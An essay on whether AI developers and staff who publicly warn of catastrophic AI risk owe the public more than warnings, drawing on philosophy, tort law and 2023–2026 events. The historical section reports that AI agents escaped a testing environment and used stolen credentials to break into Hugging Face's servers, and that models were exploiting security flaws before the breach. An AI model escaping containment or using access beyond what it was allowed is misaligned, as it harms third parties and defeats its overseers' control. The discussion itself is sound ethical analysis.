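# Whether AI Developers Who Warn of Serious Risks Should Do More Than Warn

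## Who has warned about AI, and what doing more could mean

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that it could cause a catastrophe or even kill everyone, and most of them have kept building it. Whether they owe the public more than a warning is a question about insiders, meaning people who work, or recently worked, at a company developing advanced AI, from junior staff to the chief executive. The best-known warnings come from frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

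One such insider is Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He kept his job. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, in International Business Times, quotes a follow-up post in which he called the risk from current models "low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. His figure is therefore a personal judgement about machines that do not exist yet,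 but other researchers have given similar estimates. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan also cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that loss of control over advanced AI would cause extinction or something about as bad.

If an engineer at a chemical plant said it had a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the region, his neighbours would ask what he had seen, whom he had told and why he still worked there. Hubinger can answer that his job is to reduce the danger and that he believes Anthropic is trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*, other researchers think that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building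 it first. Whether such answers are good enough depends on what people are asking of him.

### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the case for worry in 2014, but for years the public argument took place mostly among philosophers and on online forums. In March 2023 several prominent technologists signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. On May 1 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies many of today's systems, confirmed that he had left Google the week before, after working there part-time for a decade. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, not to attack the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".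 DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he also said scientists should not expand AI further until they knew whether they could control it. CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* quotes him consoling himself about his own part in developing AI with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he had not. This is the replaceability argument, which insiders who stay also rely on.

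Four weeks later, the Center for AI Safety released the one-sentence statement that most later disputes refer back to. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed the statement, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though no leader of Meta did. The statement sets a priority but assigns nobody a task, so a chief executive could sign it and continue training models without contradicting it.

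Critics noticed at once. In Amnesty International's *Global*, an opinion piece written for Al Jazeera, Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman called it a "brutal double irony" that the signatories included the people responsible for the technology, and that their companies had the power to keep it from doing harm. They asked companies to identify, disclose and remedy the harms their products may do, as the UN's principles on business and human rights require. Their piece was more concerned with discrimination and surveillance than with extinction, but the same argument applies to extinction, since someone who both causes a risk and can reduce it should do more than warn about it.

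Over the next three years, more of the warnings came from staff, often as they left. Several safety researchers quit OpenAI in 2024. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with that warning. In June, Anthropic itself asked for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21. Its August technical report showed that before the attack, the company had missed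 several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models within about a week of OpenAI's, and both companies paused some evaluations, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

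The attack is good evidence that a leading company can fail to contain the models it already has. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, since the agents were seeking information for a task. The security experts in Hall, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, argue that such incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. The reaction inside the companies was stronger. Nine people told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too fast. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter that month asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

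By September, warnings were coming from every level. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Even Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing includes "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors (Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*).

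### Acts that go beyond a warning

A person who has published a warning and wants to do more can usually start by disclosing particulars, such as what a specific model did in a test or which safeguard the company skipped. Lobbying for rules takes more time and exposes the lobbyist to colleagues who disagree. An employee can also refuse tasks, for instance by declining to work on a training run while still building the monitoring for it. Organising colleagues makes the refusal harder for managers to get round, since they cannot simply reassign one person. In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced an organising effort called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She urged those who remained to consider the leverage that staying gave them.

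People who resign lose their salary, often their unvested shares, and all access to what happens next. A quiet resignation withdraws their labour without informing anyone outside the company. Resigning publicly may inform many people, but also cause a quarrel with the former employer and perhaps with future ones. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise the company later. Closing a project or a whole company requires the greatest sacrifice, much of which the people who decide impose on others. A pause requires much less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted parts of its frontier development, and on August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

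That ranking by sacrifice is only rough. Sharing information ranks among the smaller sacrifices, but later in 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the attack. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It is unclear from the published accounts who is right. Either way, employees deciding whether to share information now have reason to expect worse consequences than before.

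### Who can do what

Capabilities research improves what AI systems can do, while safety research aims to make them reliable, controllable or harder to misuse. An act such as resigning can have opposite effects depending on which kind of work a person does. When Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned from Anthropic that September, the company lost someone doing capabilities work. Had Hubinger also resigned, it would have lost someone working on the problem that worries them both.

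| Insider | What they can change directly | What is closed to them, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Which dangers the company tests for, and what goes into its safety reports | Slowing development by refusing tasks, since the work they withhold is the protective work |
| Capabilities researcher | The speed at which models improve, usually by a little | First-hand disclosure about safety tests they took no part in |
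| Executive | Budgets, release dates, lobbying positions | Speaking as a private person; ignoring the board and investors |
| Company | Whether to train or release a model at all | Resigning from the race in a way that binds its rivals |
| Former employee | Their own public testimony, within any confidentiality agreement | Refusing tasks, pressing managers from inside, seeing new evidence |

An AI company has by far the most power over its own conduct, but some of the collective acts open to its staff are risky for the company itself. Employees of rival firms can sign a joint letter over a weekend. Two people told the New York Times that the firms fear they might face antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together.

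### Duties, expectations and admirable acts

Saying that an insider should do more can mean several things. A duty is an act that a person wrongs others by not doing. If an inspector asks an engineer about a bridge she believes will fall, she has a duty not to call it sound. An expectation is weaker. Others may reasonably expect the act and ask why it wasn't done, but a good explanation can settle the matter. When a chief executive signs a statement about extinction, for example, people may expect him to say what his company will do differently. Philosophers call acts supererogatory when they are admirable but not required. J. O. Urmson's example, in his 1958 essay *Saints and Heroes*, is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades, when nobody could have blamed him for holding back.

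People often confuse these when they argue about insiders. Kokotajlo's decision to give up his equity may have been admirable, but that does not mean colleagues who kept theirs did anything wrong. An act can also be a duty even when it requires great sacrifice. A firefighter has a duty to enter burning buildings because she took the job, has the training and is paid for it, whereas a passer-by who did the same would be a hero. An insider's role may create duties in the same way, so a demand that is unreasonable for a junior engineer may be fair for a chief executive. Some ways of doing more could also be plainly wrong. For example, publishing the details of a break-in before other firms had fixed the same vulnerabilities would help the next attacker.

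### Accountability, exit and voice

People who want more from insiders often say they want accountability. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined this in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard example is a minister answering to a parliament that can dismiss her. Hubinger's post does not meet the definition, because he explained himself to millions of readers but none of them could require a further answer. OpenAI's arrangement with METR comes closer, since METR could question the company and publish its conclusions. Bovens allows that an actor may take on the obligation voluntarily and that the consequences may be as informal as bad publicity. The arrangement is still a weak case of accountability, because OpenAI picked its own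 examiner.

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to losing confidence in an organisation: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change it from within. Parents who are unhappy with a school can move their child or complain to the head. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first, and the possibility that they will leave is part of what makes managers listen. But the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, and those who remain are the least likely to complain. This problem bears directly on AI companies. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI by May 2024. Of the ten research and policy staff credited on a safety-grants announcement the previous December, three were still there. Hirschman also noticed that people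 cannot escape a public evil by leaving. Unlike a parent who moves a child to a better school, a researcher who leaves Anthropic remains just as exposed to a runaway AI.

Finally, "accountability through advocacy" can describe two different practices. Insiders may use advocacy to try to answer for their part in creating a risk, as when a researcher who helps to build dangerous systems campaigns for laws to restrain them. Or outsiders may hold insiders to account by campaigning against what they do. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues for the second, with help from company staff who object. He wants journalists to investigate, experts to explain what companies are doing wrong, and advocates to make sure people hear about it.

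One of his examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately, which he thinks would have made it extremely hard for anyone to stop a reckless AI company. After a burst of public criticism, the company's head of federal affairs published a long defence, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite part of the text. Most of Bovens's elements are present, although nobody had the authority to demand the explanation and Wiblin thinks the promised changes are too small. An insider's advocacy has no such built-in forum. The advocate chooses the audience and the message, and can stop when the questions become awkward. A company can therefore campaign for regulation in general while resisting the people who object to the regulation it has drafted.

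## Where a duty to do more would come from

Critics who think insiders should do more than warn give different reasons, and who owes what depends on the reason. An employee who has seen alarming test results may owe the public something even if she never trained a model. A chief executive who has not read those results may owe more than she does, because he approved the training. Such a duty has five main possible sources, none of which covers every insider.

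### Special knowledge

1. Insiders foresee a grave danger that the people it threatens cannot see for themselves.
2. Anyone who foresees such a danger must take reasonable care to protect those people.
3. With advanced AI, reasonable care takes more than a general warning.

American law has a famous case of this kind. According to the complaint that followed, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore wrote to the campus police, asking for help committing Poddar to a hospital. Officers picked Poddar up, thought him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told staff to destroy the letter and Moore's notes and to take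 no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was spending the summer in Brazil. Poddar killed her in October, soon after she came home.

Her parents sued. In 1974 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who judges a patient dangerous must warn the person in danger. After psychiatrists protested, the court took the rare step of rehearing the case, and in 1976 it replaced this duty with a broader one. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a therapist must use "reasonable care to protect the intended victim", which may mean warning her, calling the police or doing something else. *Back to the Past in California* (Weinstock, Vari and colleagues, 2006) complains that people kept calling it a duty to warn. The court decided only that the parents could sue, not that Moore had been negligent. But Moore had already warned the authorities in writing, and the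 judges did not think this was necessarily enough.

Professional associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right, and a sceptic could say the same about insiders' forecasts of superintelligence. The judges answered that they expected ordinary professional skill, not perfect foresight, and that these therapists had predicted the killing. That answer only partly helps with AI, because nobody has the experience with superintelligence that psychologists have with violent patients. Someone outside Anthropic who reads the published research can form an estimate much like Hubinger's. Insiders have a clearer advantage in knowing particulars, such as what a model did in last week's test. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, bases researchers' obligations on this gap in knowledge. The agencies that buy AI systems usually cannot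 assess them, so the people who built them have to be forthcoming.

Foreseeing a danger does not normally create a legal duty either. The therapists had one because of their relationship with Poddar. The officers who held and released him had no such relationship, so they owed Tarasoff no duty. One reply is that morality is stricter than negligence law, since most people would condemn a walker who saw that a bridge was out and let the cars drive on. Another is that insiders are much more closely connected to the danger than those officers were. The Supreme Court of California's *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) discusses an earlier case in which the state placed a violent teenager in a woman's home without telling her his history. The court in that case held that those who create a hidden danger must warn the people exposed to it. The second reply is stronger, but its strength comes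 from insiders having created the danger rather than knowing about it.

The Thompson case bears on whether warning is enough. A juvenile offender in the county's custody had said that he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood if released, without saying which child. The county sent him home to his mother and told nobody. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away. The majority held that the county had no duty to warn, because there was no identifiable victim and because warnings about every such release would do little to protect anyone. An AI catastrophe would have no identifiable victim either, and the public has already heard many warnings about it. Justice Tobriner, who had written the Tarasoff opinion, dissented. If the county could not usefully warn the victims, he wrote, "reasonable care may require other action", such as telling the mother what her son had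 threatened.

The majority treated the weakness of general warnings as a reason to impose no duty, whereas Tobriner thought it could only change what the duty required. Tobriner's reasoning fits AI better. The majority relied on the California legislature's choice to have parole and probation, knowing that some releases would end badly. No legislature has voted to accept a chance of extinction in return for better AI. Warnings also work best when the people warned can act on them. Tarasoff could have stayed away from Poddar, and under a later statute a California therapist fully meets the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. A member of the public who hears that an AI may escape human control can take no such precaution.

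### Rescue

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in will muddy his clothes, but obviously he should do it. His explanation of why can be turned into an argument about insiders:

1. People who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so.
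2. A catastrophe caused by AI would be very bad, and insiders can help to prevent it.
3. They can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.

Suppose a hundred other adults are standing around the pond where a child is drowning. Each may feel no more responsible for the child than the others are. Singer replied that the child still drowns if they all do nothing, so other people's inaction does not cancel anyone's duty. This seems right, but it means the principle applies to a nurse who could spend her evenings campaigning about AI as well as to a researcher at OpenAI. The only difference is that the researcher can probably help more, and with less effort.

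A bigger difficulty is that one employee can rarely do much about the fate of humanity, whereas Singer can be almost certain of saving the child. Defenders of the argument respond by multiplying the small chance of helping by the number of lives at stake. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average over many such gambles. Lowering it by one in a billion still saves eight, and the totals are far larger if future generations count.

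With stakes that large, this reasoning would make almost any sacrifice compulsory for almost any chance of success. It also requires the employee to know whether her act will help or harm. A public resignation might persuade a senator, or it might hand her job to someone careless. By this reasoning, she should resign if she thinks that doing so has a three in a million chance of preventing extinction and a two in a million chance of causing it. But nobody can estimate such chances to within one in a million, and a tiny error could mean that resigning makes extinction more likely. Someone who wades into a pond to save a drowning child can be much surer of helping. A duty of rescue is therefore most convincing for acts that are fairly clearly helpful, such as reporting a security flaw to people who can fix it.

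The sacrifice may also be larger than muddy clothes. Someone who gives up a career to slow AI down loses a livelihood. If AI would have sped up medical research, a delay also harms patients whom a new treatment could have saved, and their lives are of comparable importance. That harm is a reason against halting AI development, but hardly a reason against telling an inspector that a model failed a safety test.

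### Complicity

Singer had nothing to do with the child's fall into the pond. Capabilities researchers cannot say the same about the models that worry them.

1. Building frontier AI as companies now do wrongs the people whom it endangers.
2. Insiders contribute to this through their work.
3. People who contribute to a wrong owe more than bystanders do towards stopping it or making up for it.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked in humanitarian aid, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, give a detailed account of such contributions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They judge how much a contributor is to blame by how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, and how much the act contributes. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, what she was contributing to. They multiply these factors, so someone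 who could not have known bears no blame, however terrible the outcome. A contributor who also shares the wrongdoer's purpose is even more to blame.

Suppose a company trains a model that later escapes and does great damage. The researcher who devised the training method made a central contribution, which he cannot take back once the model exists. The recruiter who hired him is further from the damage, and the canteen cook is further still. A safety researcher may want no part in a race, but she has contributed too if her tests give managers the confidence to release the model. Executives decide what the company does, which makes them principals in Lepora and Goodin's terms, people who commit the wrong themselves, rather than accomplices.

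An insider's best defence is that there is no wrong to be complicit in. He may think that his own work makes the world safer, or that his company does because less careful firms would lead without it. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. If he is right about his work, he has little to make up for. His colleagues who make models more capable need a different defence. A drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A company that exposes the public to a serious chance of death without their agreement does something similar, unless it is preventing a greater danger. Whether it is preventing one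 depends on facts about its rivals, and an insider who relies on those facts should have better evidence than his employer's word.

Other insiders say that their own part is too small to count. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, one participant described current systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread across the layers. Other developers in the study urged their peers to accept responsibility, and Lepora and Goodin's account supports them. On that account, a contribution counts if the wrong might well have depended on it, even if it turns out the wrong would have happened anyway. The replaceability argument therefore does not by itself clear a contributor of responsibility.

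Lepora and Goodin argue that people who are complicit in a wrong do not always have to leave. Their example is the camps that held Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide, where aid workers who fed the refugees also fed the killers who controlled the camps. Some organisations left, and others stayed because innocent people would have gone hungry. On this view, those who stayed were complicit but may still have done the right thing. A researcher's contribution to the danger creates an obligation, but he could likewise meet it without resigning, by moving to work that reduces the danger or by using his standing to press for limits.

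### Professional role

1. Members of a profession that can endanger the public must put its safety ahead of their employer's wishes.
2. AI researchers belong to such a profession.
3. If an employer overrules them on a serious matter of safety, they must take it further.

American engineers already work under rules like these. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society for computer scientists, adopted a similar rule in its 2018 code. Members must report signs of risk in a system, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They should check their evidence first, because careless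 reports also do harm.

Engineers have a duty to the public because the public can't check their work. People who drive over a bridge have to trust whoever designed it, and people who use an AI system are in much the same position. An AI researcher might object that she signed a contract with a company, not with the public, but the same is true of most engineers.

It is harder to show that AI research is a profession in the relevant sense. A state board can take away an engineer's licence, whereas the ACM can do little more than expel a member, and researchers need not join. Licensing has never become common in software. The American body that sets engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 because it considered knowledge in the field too immature. Knowledge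 of frontier AI is even less mature. An examiner can ask a civil engineer what load a beam will bear, but there is no agreed answer to how people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

A duty can exist without a licensing board to enforce it, as surgeons had duties to patients before anyone licensed them. But a board makes refusing easier. An engineer who refuses to approve a design can tell her manager that she might lose her licence if she approved it. An AI researcher has no such board, so she can point only to her own judgement and is more exposed if she refuses.

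Even engineers need not report every disagreement to an outside authority. Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule staff, and an employee may not have all the relevant information. The philosophers Richard De George and Michael Davis have each proposed tests for when an employee must go outside the company. The professional argument therefore supports a duty to act on serious, well-documented dangers, and a much weaker duty to act on a general worry about AI.

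### Promises

1. AI companies promised the public and their recruits that safety would come first.
2. People who make such promises must keep them.
3. Keeping them takes more than issuing warnings.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. In July 2023, while recruiting researchers for a new team on controlling superintelligence, OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share.

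A company's promise to commit 20% of its computers should be taken literally, particularly when a candidate has turned down another job because of it. This holds even if the company's stated duty to humanity can fairly be dismissed as mission-statement language that nobody takes literally.

A junior engineer who joined last year made none of these promises, so they do not bind him. They bind the executives who made them and, to a lesser degree, the staff who repeated them to candidates. Most employees are people to whom the promises were made. They have a claim against the company, which gives them a right to press managers for the missing computers, but not a duty to do so without some further reason.

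Executives may answer that competition has changed their circumstances since 2018, and such a change does sometimes justify breaking a promise. Even then, the person who breaks it should explain why to those who relied on it and do something to repair the loss, and signing another statement about extinction does neither.

### Which insiders owe which acts

A safety researcher who has watched a model break out of its test environment has a strong duty to make sure someone who can act on it finds out. If her work reduces the danger, she has little complicity in it. Her colleague who made the model better at hacking may never have heard about the test and so have nothing to disclose, but he has more reason than she does to change what he works on.

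The grounds can also conflict for one person. An employee has a reason to stay if she wants to keep learning about new dangers, because she would lose access by leaving. But if she also trains models, she adds to the risk with every training run, which is a reason to leave. A former employee no longer faces this conflict, but he may still owe something for work he did years ago. Testifying to a legislature could be one way to meet that obligation.

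Executives have the least excuse for only warning, because they made the promises, can ask to see any test result and decide how fast the company moves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned about scaling at full speed, according to Axios, and he has a say in how fast his own company scales. A junior researcher who gave the same warning might have done all that anyone could expect of her.

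### What AI researchers think their responsibilities are

The largest survey on the subject, from University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 responses. To the team's surprise, two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), reports that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

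Agreeing with a statement like that does not commit anyone to a particular act. Most respondents also did not have extinction in mind. When the survey asked what worried them most, about 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while nearly a quarter named some form of misuse or overuse by other people. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it. The respondents are also a poor guide to frontier companies, since 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

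Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about catastrophe directly but got far fewer responses, 111 from 1,090 emails. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They seem to regard concern as part of a researcher's job even if the risks are overstated.

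*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 specialists in AI risk. They gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Only nine of the specialists said they worked at a frontier AI company, about 4% of those who named a type of employer, so the result mainly shows what outsiders expect of insiders. None of these surveys can settle whether employees at frontier companies would accept a duty to refuse work or resign.

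### Whether the duty asks too much

Critics of Singer have long complained that his principle demands too much. There is always another child to save, so anyone who followed it fully would keep giving until she was nearly as poor as the people she helped. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that nobody has to do more than she would have to if everyone else did their part. A researcher who accepts this could say that slowing a whole industry is far more than her share.

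This reply answers the argument from rescue well but the argument from complicity poorly. A factory owner who is poisoning a river can't excuse himself by saying that stopping would be expensive or that other factories haven't stopped, because he is being asked to stop his own poisoning, not to save strangers from someone else's. A capabilities researcher who believes that his own work endangers people is in the factory owner's position, not that of the rescuer in Singer's argument.

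Even when there are several ways to meet a duty, what can be expected of someone depends partly on how much they would have to sacrifice. An engineer on an American work visa may have only 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job, while a senior colleague may have enough shares to retire. Both could write an internal memo or ask to change teams. If those steps fail, it is reasonable to expect the senior colleague to take risks that would be heroic for the engineer.

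### Leaving the decision to governments

One might think that in a democracy, experts should report what they know and elected governments should decide what to do about it. Engineers have no mandate to choose how much risk a society takes. An insider who sabotaged a training run because he put the risk at 10% would impose his estimate on everyone, including people who want the technology.

The public appears to favor this arrangement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting AI safety standards, and 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. But The Straits Times' report on the poll, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, adds that little federal action had followed. AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony transcribed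 on openparliament.ca, that company chief executives are also scared of what they are building and want outside intervention to defuse the race, but generally do not believe that this is possible.

Until a government decides, companies in effect make the decision by carrying on. The division of labour is therefore a sound objection to insiders who would take the decision away from the public, but a weak one to those who would help the public make it. Experts do their part in that division when they give a regulator test results or explain to legislators what a draft law would miss. A company also cannot appeal to the division of labour while it lobbies to keep the government from acting. Moore did what this objection recommends when he reported Poddar to the police, but they released Poddar, and Moore still knew about a threat that Tarasoff had not been told about.

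### The sceptics' case

The arguments for a duty to do more may not apply if the danger is small. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. They expect people to stay in control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They also think drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire by concentrating power in a few firms. If they are right, an engineer who gives up her career to prevent extinction is making an unnecessary sacrifice.

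O'Donovan and colleagues take their 3% figure as a sign that most researchers see AI in this way too. The figure is weak support because respondents were naming their greatest worry, and a person can worry most about misinformation while still thinking that extinction has a one in ten chance. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability itself. Smartmania reports that the 1,489 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that such questions treat researchers as able to predict the future. In both surveys about a tenth or fewer of those invited replied, and both predate the attack on Hugging Face.

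Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent online poll of 103 published researchers, conducted in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that worried insiders are not unusual in the field.

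How likely a danger must be before someone has a duty to act also depends on the proposed action. In Thompson the majority borrowed a calculation about a test that is 95% accurate at spotting future killers. Among 100,000 people, of whom 100 will kill, the test picks out 95 of the killers and 4,995 harmless people, too many to justify locking up everyone it flags. Tobriner pointed out that the calculation was about locking people up, whereas the question for him was whether the county should have warned the offender's mother. Similarly, a government should want strong evidence before it shuts down an AI company, but an employee needs much less before she sends a worrying test result to a regulator. She would have reason to send it even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right, because they also take accidents and misuse seriously.

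### Whether belief or truth decides

If the sceptics are right and Hubinger is wrong, whether he ever had a duty to do more depends on the kind of duty. Derek Parfit distinguished between what people ought to do given the facts (whether or not they know them), given their beliefs, and given their evidence. Philosophers call these fact-relative, belief-relative and evidence-relative duties.

The philosopher Frank Jackson showed in 1991 why the facts alone are a bad guide to what someone should do. In his example, a doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint a drug that will partly relieve it. She also has two other drugs, one that would cure him completely and one that would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the partial remedy, even though she knows the cure would be better. Insiders face the same kind of choice, because they have to act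 before anyone knows how dangerous advanced AI will be.

If a duty to do more depended only on believing in the danger, the people who worry most would carry the whole burden. California came close to such a rule in 2004. David Goldstein, a therapist, learned from a patient's father that the patient was thinking of harming his ex-girlfriend's new partner. Goldstein urged the father to take the patient to hospital and later argued against discharging him. A psychiatrist there discharged him anyway, and the next day the patient killed the new partner. An appeals court held that Goldstein might be liable because he had believed in the danger and had not warned the victim. Weinstock and colleagues point out that a negligent therapist who dismissed the threat without assessing it would apparently not have been liable, because he would not have believed it. A similar rule for AI companies would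 burden Hubinger but excuse a colleague who deliberately avoided reading safety reports.

The majority in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* avoided this by covering what a therapist should have realised under the standards of the profession, as well as what he did realise. Justice Mosk objected in a separate opinion that this would lead courts into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", and he would have limited the duty to violence that the therapist actually predicted. His objection is reasonable for superintelligence, since no profession has a standard for forecasting it, but it is weaker for the events that insiders deal with every week. For example, a competent security engineer should recognise that a model has broken out of its test environment, whatever her views on extinction risk.

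A duty should depend on the evidence, including evidence that an insider could easily have looked at and didn't. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction ought to test that figure against the best arguments of people who reject it. If she still believes it afterwards, she cannot excuse herself by saying that the sceptics may be right, because her estimate already allows a 90% chance that humanity survives.

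## Telling the public what insiders know

An insider who says that AI could kill everyone has told the public what he fears, but not necessarily anything he has seen. Most people can do little with that. A disclosure is more useful because it covers what happened, how likely the insider thinks serious harm is, and what the company did about it. Suppose an engineer reports that a model got out of its test environment in March, that she expects the next one to do the same, and that her managers knew and carried on. A regulator can then ask for the logs, a rival company can check its own systems for the same flaw, and the managers have to explain themselves or deny the report.

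### Sharma's letter and Robinson's essay

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until February 2026. In his farewell letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name a decision in which people had given in to those pressures, or anyone who had applied them. Landymore called the letter "poetry-laden" in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that Sharma had not specified why he was leaving.

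A footnote partly explains the vagueness. Sharma had gone into more detail in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside the company. He would have liked to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. He had also meant the letter as a goodbye and was surprised that so many strangers read it, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at whistleblowing. Still, readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic was cutting corners learned only that someone in a position to know was uneasy.

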